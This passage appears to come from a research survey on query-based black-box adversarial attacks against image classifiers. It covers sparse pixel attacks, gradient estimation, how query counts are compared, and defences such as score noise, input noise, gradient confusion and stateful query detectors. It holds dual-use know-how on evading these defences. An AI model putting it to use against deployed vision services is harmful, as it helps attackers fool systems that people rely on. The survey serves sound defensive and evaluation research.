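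sPGD learns its own ranking of pixels. It gives every pixel a colour change and a score, applies the colour changes only at the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, and uses the gradient to update both. Small changes to the scores often leave the top $k$ the same, so if the set hasn't changed for three steps, the attack redraws all the scores at random. One of the two runs updates the colours only at the selected pixels, while the other updates colours everywhere, which helps it explore. Zhong and Liu found that the two runs complement each other.

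The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 50 pixels. The GreedyPixel column is explained below.

| Network | Sparse-RS | Better sPGD run | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | GreedyPixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 6.5% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| First ResNet-50, robust | 9.5% | 10.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 34.1% |
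| Second ResNet-50, robust | 9.3% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 31.5% |
| XCiT transformer, robust | 40.3% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 58.6% |

Whether gradients or random swaps work better depends on the network. On the transformer, sPGD succeeded on about ten more pictures in every hundred than Sparse-RS did, but on two of the ResNet-50s it succeeded on slightly fewer. Sparse-RS did far better on the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against sparse attacks, where it failed on 35% and 61% of the pictures, while sPGD failed on at least 75% and 80%.

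GRS beat the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or came within a percentage point of it in 17 of the paper's 18 main settings. Its lead was statistically significant in 8 settings, and the ensemble was significantly better on one CIFAR-10 network. GRS also needed less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS needs up to 30,000 forward passes per picture and the ensemble up to 70,000.

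By the same count, Sparse-RS needs only 10,000. The paper doesn't run Sparse-RS for 30,000 queries, so it's unclear how much of GRS's lead comes from the gradient and how much from using three times the computation.

The attack in the GreedyPixel column uses the target's own gradient to rank the pixels once on the clean picture. It then goes through the top 50 and keeps the best of eight colours for each. This is the simplest form of selection by importance, and it did much worse than blind swaps on every network. But the comparison is unfavourable to GreedyPixel, which uses only 400 queries (eight for each of 50 pixels) and can't replace a bad pixel with a better one. Wang and colleagues designed it for attacks that may change many more pixels.

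### What this means for a map made from queries

An attacker who uses finite differences, random directions or compressed sensing is trying to estimate from queries the gradient that GRS already has. For single-pixel repaints on ImageNet, even ranking the candidates by the exact gradient gives an order that has little to do with their true effects, so more accurate estimates wouldn't fix the ranking. The attacker would have to measure something other than the derivative, such as the effect of the full repaint, which takes one query for each combination of pixel and colour.

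The finding doesn't apply to attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, because the gradient predicts the effects of small changes much better than those of large ones. It is also weak evidence about maps of whole regions. Low correlations don't always make a ranking useless. On one of the networks trained against sparse attacks, both rankings were slightly worse than chance, yet the share of pictures left unbroken was 3.4 points lower with GRS than with Sparse-RS. The paper doesn't explain why.

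The gradient was also more useful early on. Before step 100, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's swaps on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and 1.2 to 4.3 times as often on ImageNet. Part of this advantage comes from better colours. A black-box attacker can barely estimate the gradient within 100 queries, so a surrogate model is more helpful at that stage.

Ranking the pixels to drop is more promising for a black-box attacker because it doesn't require a gradient. With 50 changed pixels, the attacker can restore each one in turn and measure how much worse the loss gets, which takes 50 queries. The paper estimates that choosing drops by the gradient's ranking would raise the share of successful swaps by 27 to 52% on the four robust ImageNet networks. If a measured ranking does as well, the attacker makes up for the 50 queries after roughly 100 to 190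 more.

By then, successful swaps would have replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the 50 pixels. Some of the measurements would therefore be out of date, though the others might still be accurate. In the paper, the effect of a swap had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and dropping the other. So a pixel's effect hardly depends on any one other change, but it could still shift after dozens of them.

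### How far query counts can be compared

Most attack papers report a success rate and an average number of queries, and it is tempting to line the numbers up. Mahmood and Rathbun show how this can go wrong. On Inception v3, the Square Attack paper reports a success rate of 92.2%, while the paper on another attack, ZO-ADMM, reports 100%. But Square Attack had to keep its change within a fixed Euclidean distance, and ZO-ADMM only had to change the label. (Mahmood and Rathbun give 100% in their text and 98% in their table.)

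They propose describing each success rate by whether the label must be wrong, whether the attack must finish within a query budget, and whether the change must stay within a distance limit. ZORO's 90% success rate, for example, was measured with a query budget but no distance limit.

Mahmood and Rathbun's scheme doesn't capture every difference between attacks. They mark all seven score-based attacks in their survey as having no query budget, including PPBA, the low-frequency attack of Li, Ji and colleagues. But PPBA's published results come from tests that stopped at 2,000 queries.

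Counting failures differently can change an average as much as changing the attack. In Croce and colleagues' results for VGG-16 and 50 pixels, PGD$_0$ with an estimated gradient averaged 5,563 queries and Sparse-RS averaged 737, a ratio of 7.5. These averages count each failure as 10,000 queries. Without the failures, they fall to about 960 and 510, a ratio of 1.9. The smaller ratio doesn't reflect PGD$_0$'s failure on half of the pictures.

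An attack that gives up early looks especially good when its average query count includes only successes. On ResNet-50 with a Euclidean limit of 5, PPBA averaged 668 queries and succeeded on 84.8% of pictures. Excluding failures lowers its average to about 430, well below Square Attack's 616, though Square Attack succeeded on 99.3%.

Success rates can also differ in which pictures they cover. For the same runs of ADMM, a weak attack, on VGG-16, Croce and colleagues report a success rate of 8.3% and an error rate of 30.3%. The error rate is higher because it also counts the pictures that the network gets wrong without an attack, about a quarter of the total.

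Even for a single attack, the limit and the target change the query count several-fold. These are the untargeted results for Square Attack in Mahmood and Rathbun's survey:

| Limit on the change | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 100%, 73 queries | 99.7%, 197 queries |
| $\ell_2$, 5 | 99.3%, 616 queries | 92.2%, 1,100 queries |

Some attackers also start with information that the query count doesn't reflect. TREMBA, which is prepared on a surrogate model, took 27 queries on average to fool a ResNet-34 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, while Square Attack took 73 on a ResNet-50. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the target networks differ and TREMBA's count leaves out the work of finding a suitable surrogate and preparing the attack on it. Using a surrogate doesn't guarantee a low count, either. P-RGF also uses one, and it took 812 queries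 on Inception v3, about four times as many as Square Attack.

Papers on label-only attacks are even harder to compare with the rest. Two in the survey, GeoDA and qFool, report the median size of the change after a fixed number of queries, but not the share of pictures on which the attack succeeded within a given limit.

A result on one old network is also weak evidence about others. The survey's ImageNet results for score-based attacks all come from ResNets and Inception v3, which are convolutional networks, and the image attacks that used compressed sensing were tested only on Inception v3. In the GRS experiments, changing 50 blindly chosen pixels failed on 5.3% of pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 40.3% with a robust transformer, and the ranking of the attacks changed from network to network.

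Mahmood and Rathbun collected published numbers without rerunning the attacks, whereas *BlackboxBench* (2023) implements score-based, decision-based and transfer-based attacks itself. Its code has a common template for each type. The decision-based template, for example, has slots for the starting point, the proposed change and the test for accepting it, with settings for the maximum change and the maximum number of queries. Running attacks this way removes differences in query limits, maximum change and target networks, but a researcher still has to decide how to account for an attacker's use of a surrogate model.

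### The comparison that is missing

To find out which way of choosing pixels or directions saves the most queries, one would run compressed sensing, principal components, importance maps and random search against the same networks with the same budget. The main experiments on these methods each cover only part of that:

| Experiment | Compressed sensing | Principal components | Importance map | Random search |
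| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZORO | yes | no | no | no |
| ZO-BCD | yes | no | no | no |
| Components of images (Bhagoji and colleagues) | no | yes | no | no |
| QEBA | no | yes | no | no |
| Saliency Attack | no | no | yes, from an object detector | yes |
| GreedyPixel | no | no | yes, from a surrogate | yes, with a record of useful pixels |
| Sparse-RS | no | no | yes, from estimated gradients | yes |
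| GRS | no | no | yes, from the true gradient | yes |

None of these experiments compares more than two of the four methods, though someone may have run the full comparison elsewhere. Several compare importance maps with random search, but none compares compressed sensing or principal components with each other or with either of those methods. The closest link between compressed sensing and principal components is a plot by Ilyas and colleagues, which shows how concentrated the same gradients are in a pixel basis and in a PCA basis but doesn't involve an attack.

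ZORO and Sparse-RS can't be compared through a shared baseline either, because they were tested against it on different tasks and networks. The baseline is ZO-AdaMM, which estimates gradients from random directions. ZORO beat it by 90% to 81% when attacking individual pictures on Inception v3 with no fixed limit on the change. The patch version of Sparse-RS beat it by 70.8% to 45.8% on VGG-16, where the task was to find a single patch that makes the network give a chosen label to any picture.

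A fair test is also harder to design because the methods suit different limits on the perturbation. Adding a principal component to an image usually changes every pixel, so an attacker with a pixel budget can't apply it directly. Sparse-RS needs a pixel budget or a patch, while ZORO's attack on Inception v3 penalized the number of changed values but set no hard limit on it. An $\ell_\infty$ limit would suit most of the methods, but the random search method for that limit is Square Attack, which doesn't choose individual pixels.

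## Which defences hide the information that selection needs?

The attacks described so far rely on a service that returns accurate scores and answers every query. The defender runs the service and can change both by adding random noise, distorting the scores on purpose, or looking for attacks among the incoming pictures.

### How noise swamps a small difference

A finite difference estimates a derivative by dividing the difference between two scores by the step size $\delta$. If each score has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference has an error of about $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and the estimated derivative has an error of about $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\delta$.

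Pixel 6 in the eight-pixel example has a derivative of 4. If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the step is 0.001, the loss changes by 0.004, but the error in the gap is 0.014. The estimate is therefore 4 give or take 14, and it has the wrong sign 39% of the time.

A larger step reduces the effect of the noise, but the loss is curved, so the slope over a long step differs from the slope at the starting point. If the second derivative is 50, the difference for a step of size $\delta$ is $50\,\delta/2$.

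| Step | Error from noise | Error from curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.024 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.5 |

The best step is about 0.024, where the two errors add up to 1.2, or 30% of the derivative. The attacker can't reduce this total without repeating queries.

ZORO, the compressed-sensing method, has the same problem. Its error bound contains the terms $2\tau\sigma/\delta$ and $\tau\delta H/2$, where $\sigma$ is now the largest error in any answer, $H$ is the summed curvature and $\tau$ is about 10. The best step is $2\sqrt{\sigma/H}$, which leaves an error of

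$$2\tau\sqrt{\sigma H}.$$

The guarantee holds only down to this floor. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $H=50$, the floor is 14, more than three times the length of the gradient in the example, so the guarantee is useless here. Averaging $M$ answers to the same query divides $\sigma$ by $\sqrt M$, but the floor is proportional to $\sqrt\sigma$, so halving the floor takes 16 times as many queries. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Gaussian noise, because Gaussian errors have no upper limit.

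The damage from an error in the score also depends on how much of the picture a probe changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradient entries averaging about 0.02 in magnitude on an ordinary ResNet-50, so moving one input value by 0.001 changes the loss by about 0.00002. Moving every value up or down at random by 0.001 typically changes the loss by about 0.008 or more. A score error of 0.01 is 500 times the first change and about the same size as the second.

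### Noise on the scores

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding independent Gaussian noise to each class probability before returning it. ZOO, which estimates the derivative for one coordinate at a time, failed even when the noise variance was about 0.000001. ZOO's step was 0.0001, so that noise adds an error of about 7 to each derivative estimate.

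*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to the bandit attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The table gives success rates on 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Variance of the noise | NES | Bandit attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.0576 | 1% | 6% |

The NES results fit the rough calculation above. At a variance of 0.0001, the noise has $\sigma=0.01$, about the size of the differences that NES measures, and the attack still mostly works. At a variance of 0.01, the noise is ten times as large and the attack collapses.

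Both papers report no loss of accuracy at a variance of 0.0001, but accuracy could fall sharply at higher variances. Khan and colleagues give a formula for the most noise a defender can add while keeping label errors below a chosen rate, but it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. For two classes 0.5 apart and an error rate of 1%, the formula allows $\sigma=0.33$ instead of the correct 0.15. At $\sigma=0.33$, the classes would swap places 14% of the time.

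ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and each one gets its own noise. At the highest variance in the table, the largest of the 1,000 noise values is typically about 0.78. An image that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence would then come back with the wrong label about three times in ten. Few customers would probably accept a service with the noise level in the table's last row.

An attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. In 2019, Khan and colleagues let ZOO average up to 100 answers and doubled its iterations, but the attack did no better. Averaging 100 answers reduces the error only tenfold, which is little help when the error is hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical derivative. Park and colleagues later found that averaging did work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with $\sigma=1$, when ZOO used Newton's method instead of Adam as its optimiser, so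 the earlier failure was partly due to the attack's settings.

### Noise on the picture

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the service instead adds Gaussian noise of size $\nu$ to every value of the incoming picture and classifies the result. This defence needs no extra passes through the network.

What matters is how $\nu$ compares with the attacker's own step $\mu$. A Gaussian probe $u$ changes the loss by about $\mu\langle g,u\rangle$, and the defender's noise changes it by a similar expression with $\nu$ in place of $\mu$. If the loss is linear and each of two answers carries its own noise, a comparison between them points the wrong way with probability

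$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

Random search would wrongly accept or reject a change 4% of the time if the defender's noise is a tenth of the attacker's step, 30% if they are equal, and 49% if the noise is 20 times larger, which is close to chance.

Qin and colleagues' theorems are weaker evidence than this. They show that an upper limit on the attacker's query count grows with $\nu/\mu$, but the actual count could be far below it. Their limit on the probability of a wrong comparison is about $2\nu/\mu$ for Gaussian probes, which exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the noise is more than half the step. The case for the defence therefore rests on the experiments.

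In those experiments, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet also increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for the bandit attack. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when both $\nu$ and $\mu$ were 0.01, so a small amount of noise isn't always a defence.

The next table gives the share of $\ell_\infty$ attacks ($\ell_2$ for SimBA) that did not succeed within 10,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack's step and its number of repeated queries against the defences.

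| | No defence | Noise of 0.02 | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 0% | 24.5% | 72.4% | 86.4% |
| Bandit attack | 2% | 53.6% | 41.6% | 81.0% |
| Tile search (Moon and colleagues) | 0% | 54.0% | 20.0% | 86.5% |
| SimBA | 28.1% | 61.2% | 65.1% | 95.3% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 10.1% | 15.9% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 74.9% | 73.0% | 61.6% | 58.2% |

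Noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by about two points and stops half of the runs of Moon and colleagues' tile search, but only a tenth of Square Attack's. The tile search ranks tiles by their measured gains, and a tile often ranks first because noise inflated its measurement. Square Attack is less affected because it compares only two images at a time, and they differ by a whole square of large changes.

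Adversarial training shrinks the gradient, which weakens the effects of the attacker's step and of noise added to the picture in the same proportion, so the ratio between them should stay the same. Combining adversarial training with noise helps because adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy to noise, so the defender can add more.

Averaging helped some attacks more than others. In a separate ImageNet test, Qin and colleagues kept the budget at 10,000 queries and let attackers average ten answers for each input. The failure rate fell from 35.3% to 17.1% for Square Attack and from 60.4% to 49.0% for the bandit attack. For NES it rose from 76.2% to 78.1%, and even with ten times the budget it fell only to 69.1%. NES already averages over many random directions, so querying a new direction is at least as useful as repeating an old one. Square Attack accepts or rejects each proposed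 change, and averaging prevents some wrong decisions.

### Distorting the scores on purpose

Because averaging wears down random noise, Javeri and colleagues use a defence with no randomness, which returns the same altered scores every time it sees the same picture. Their method, gradient confusion, works as follows:

1. Compute the class probabilities and the Jacobian of the logits.
2. Work out how the scores would have to change for the attacker's loss to appear to slope the wrong way.
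3. Search for a probability vector that comes as close to this as possible, keeping the summed change below a limit of 0.5. On ImageNet, only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities are free to move.
4. If the top class has changed, restore it.

This adds about 15% to the running time. The table gives success rates for a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. The noise on the picture was 0.01, and the noise on the logits had a standard deviation of 1.

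| Attack | No defence | Noise on the picture | Noise on the scores | Gradient confusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 47.7% | 28.1% |
| Sign-based attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 38.8% | 14.5% |
| Square Attack, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 30.7% |
| BruSLeAttack, pixel budget | 79.8% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 38.6% |

BruSLeAttack is the only one of these that chooses individual pixels, and adding noise to the picture did nothing to stop it, probably because it repaints pixels completely. On a CIFAR-10 picture with gradient entries of equal size, fully repainting one pixel changes the loss by up to about four times as much as the noise does. By the same calculation, the noise on an ImageNet picture changes the loss almost twice as much as the repaint does, so the defence might work better there. Javeri and colleagues tested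 BruSLeAttack only on CIFAR-10.

Gradient confusion halved BruSLeAttack's success rate and reduced the other attacks' rates by more. Square Attack's successful runs averaged 11 queries under this defence, compared with 112 without a defence, which suggests that they succeeded almost immediately and that the later search achieved little.

It's less clear that misdirected gradients caused the success rate to fall from 99% to 31%. Along runs of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the direction implied by the altered scores averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker who followed it would still make about 89% of the progress per step that the true direction allows. For very small steps, a random search would make the wrong decision about 15% of the time. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the fall. Javeri and colleagues' convergence argument also needs an angle of more than 90 degrees,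 and the largest they report, on ImageNet, is 84.4. They acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause.

Clean accuracy doesn't change, because the top class stays the same, but the scores become less reliable. Over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the summed change in the class probabilities averaged 0.58, more than the limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the probabilities after the search. A change of 0.58 can mean that 29 percentage points of probability moved from one class to others. Adding noise to the scores gave an average summed change of 0.26.

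On an ImageNet vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of pictures against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA, an earlier defence that also reshapes the scores. Javeri and colleagues then tried two attacks that adapt to defences, one that averages ten answers and another, Pendulum, that reverses direction when progress stalls. They present the success rates of the better of the two, 30.1% against gradient confusion and 40.5% against AAA, as the worst case for each defence.

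30.1% is lower than the plain attack's 33.8%, if both tests used the same limits. Averaging identical answers wastes nine tenths of the queries. So neither attack was really adapted to gradient confusion, and the defence's strength against an adapted attack remains unknown.

### Recognising an attack by its queries

A defender can also leave the scores unchanged and look for attacks in the queries. Attackers send long runs of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful defence stores recent queries, compares each new one with them, and rejects it or bans the account if the match is too close.

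Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, make the comparison fast with hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the input. Blacklight processes each picture in these steps:

1. Round the pixel values to coarse levels, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Cut the picture into short runs of values and compute a hash for each run.
3. Keep a small set of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
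4. Count how many of them match any stored fingerprint, and flag the query if there are too many.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight on five attacks, including NES, HopSkipJumpAttack and the tile search. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in each attack except the Boundary Attack, which starts from a different picture and took just under 40 queries to detect. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded.

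PIHA, a detector from 2023, compares pictures by a perceptual hash, which is designed to be similar for pictures that look the same. To compute the hash, PIHA blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in each block of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

Any such detector has to decide how similar is too similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit on how well it can do. Suppose it flags two pictures whose features are closer than a threshold. To catch a probe, the threshold must be at least as large as the change that the probe makes to the features. To avoid false alarms, it must be smaller than the usual distance between unrelated pictures. Combining the two gives

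$$\text{detection rate}\;\le\;P\!\left(\|\text{probe}\|\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-F}\right),$$

where $F$ is the false-alarm rate, $M$ is the average distance between unrelated queries, and $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's features stretch distances. Lowering $F$ lowers the limit on detection.

The limit is very loose, though. The fraction on the right is never smaller than $M$. If two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by 0.3 per input value, $M$ is about 116, while Gaussian noise of 0.01 per value has a length of only 3.9. The theorem therefore allows a detection rate of practically 100% for such probes. Measurements by Hooda and colleagues are more informative. They ran Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures each from TinyImages and ImageNet, and in every case a higher detection rate came with more false alarms. On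 ImageNet, PIHA had a higher detection rate than Blacklight at the same false alarm rate.

False alarms are a particular problem for customers who send similar pictures for good reasons, such as frames from a surveillance camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second test that checks whether the scores for a group of similar queries are correlated over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores should depend on one another, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary frames to be independent.

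On sequences that mixed ordinary and attack queries, the reported detection rate was 100% with 6% false alarms, compared with 97% detection and 42% false alarms for other recent detectors. The assumption of independence is doubtful for a slowly changing scene, where neighbouring frames should get similar scores. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, a 6% false-alarm rate would give the defender about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

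### How the selection methods should fare

None of these defence papers tests ZORO, fixed principal components or a surrogate's importance map, so the table is mostly inferred from how the methods work. Its first column groups the methods by what they measure.

| Method | What the attacker reads from a query | Expected damage from noisy scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coordinate at a time | a tiny change in the loss | very high, as the ZOO tests confirm |
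| Compressed sensing | a small change from moving every value | high, because the attacker also has to pick the largest entries from a noisy ranking |
| Principal components, tiles, low frequencies | a small change, but a larger one for a probe of the same length | somewhat lower |
| Covering blocks of the picture | a large drop in the score | low |
| Surrogate model, object detector or edge filter | nothing, for the map itself | none for the map, some for the queries that follow |
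| Blind swaps of whole pixels | whether a large change helps | low at first, higher once the remaining gains are small |

When an attack searches a subspace, the typical change in the loss grows with the square root of the query saving. The share of the gradient that QEBA captures suggests a fourfold saving, which would only double that change and so give the attack modest protection. The bandit attack uses tiles, and its success rate still fell from 92% to 7% in Park and colleagues' tests.

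Gradient confusion should hinder all the score-based methods, however large their changes, because repeating a query returns the same distorted scores. It should not affect label-only attacks, since the label stays the same. A surrogate's map would also be unaffected, but the attacker still needs the target's scores to decide which changes to keep.

It is unclear whether selective probing is easier to recognise than dense probing, because none of these papers compares the two directly. Lee and colleagues' detector caught attacks that change the whole picture, as well as SimBA, which changes the picture along one direction at a time, and Square Attack, which changes one square at a time. Hooda and colleagues' theorem assumes independent noise on every input value, so it doesn't apply to sparse probes or probes from a small subspace.

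Blacklight's design suggests that it should easily detect sparse probes. With runs of 50 values, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3,010 runs, and changing 50 pixels can affect at most 150 of them. At least 95% of the hashes would therefore match those of the original picture. This calculation is based on the design and would need testing on an attack such as Sparse-RS.

Using fewer queries doesn't help much against a detector that needs only a few to spot an attack. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query, which is more than any selection method could learn. Their detector, Blacklight, still caught all the attacks that used this gradient in Carlini and Wagner's white-box method, and 81% of those that used it in projected gradient descent. That method takes repeated steps along the gradient while keeping the change to the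 image within a set limit.
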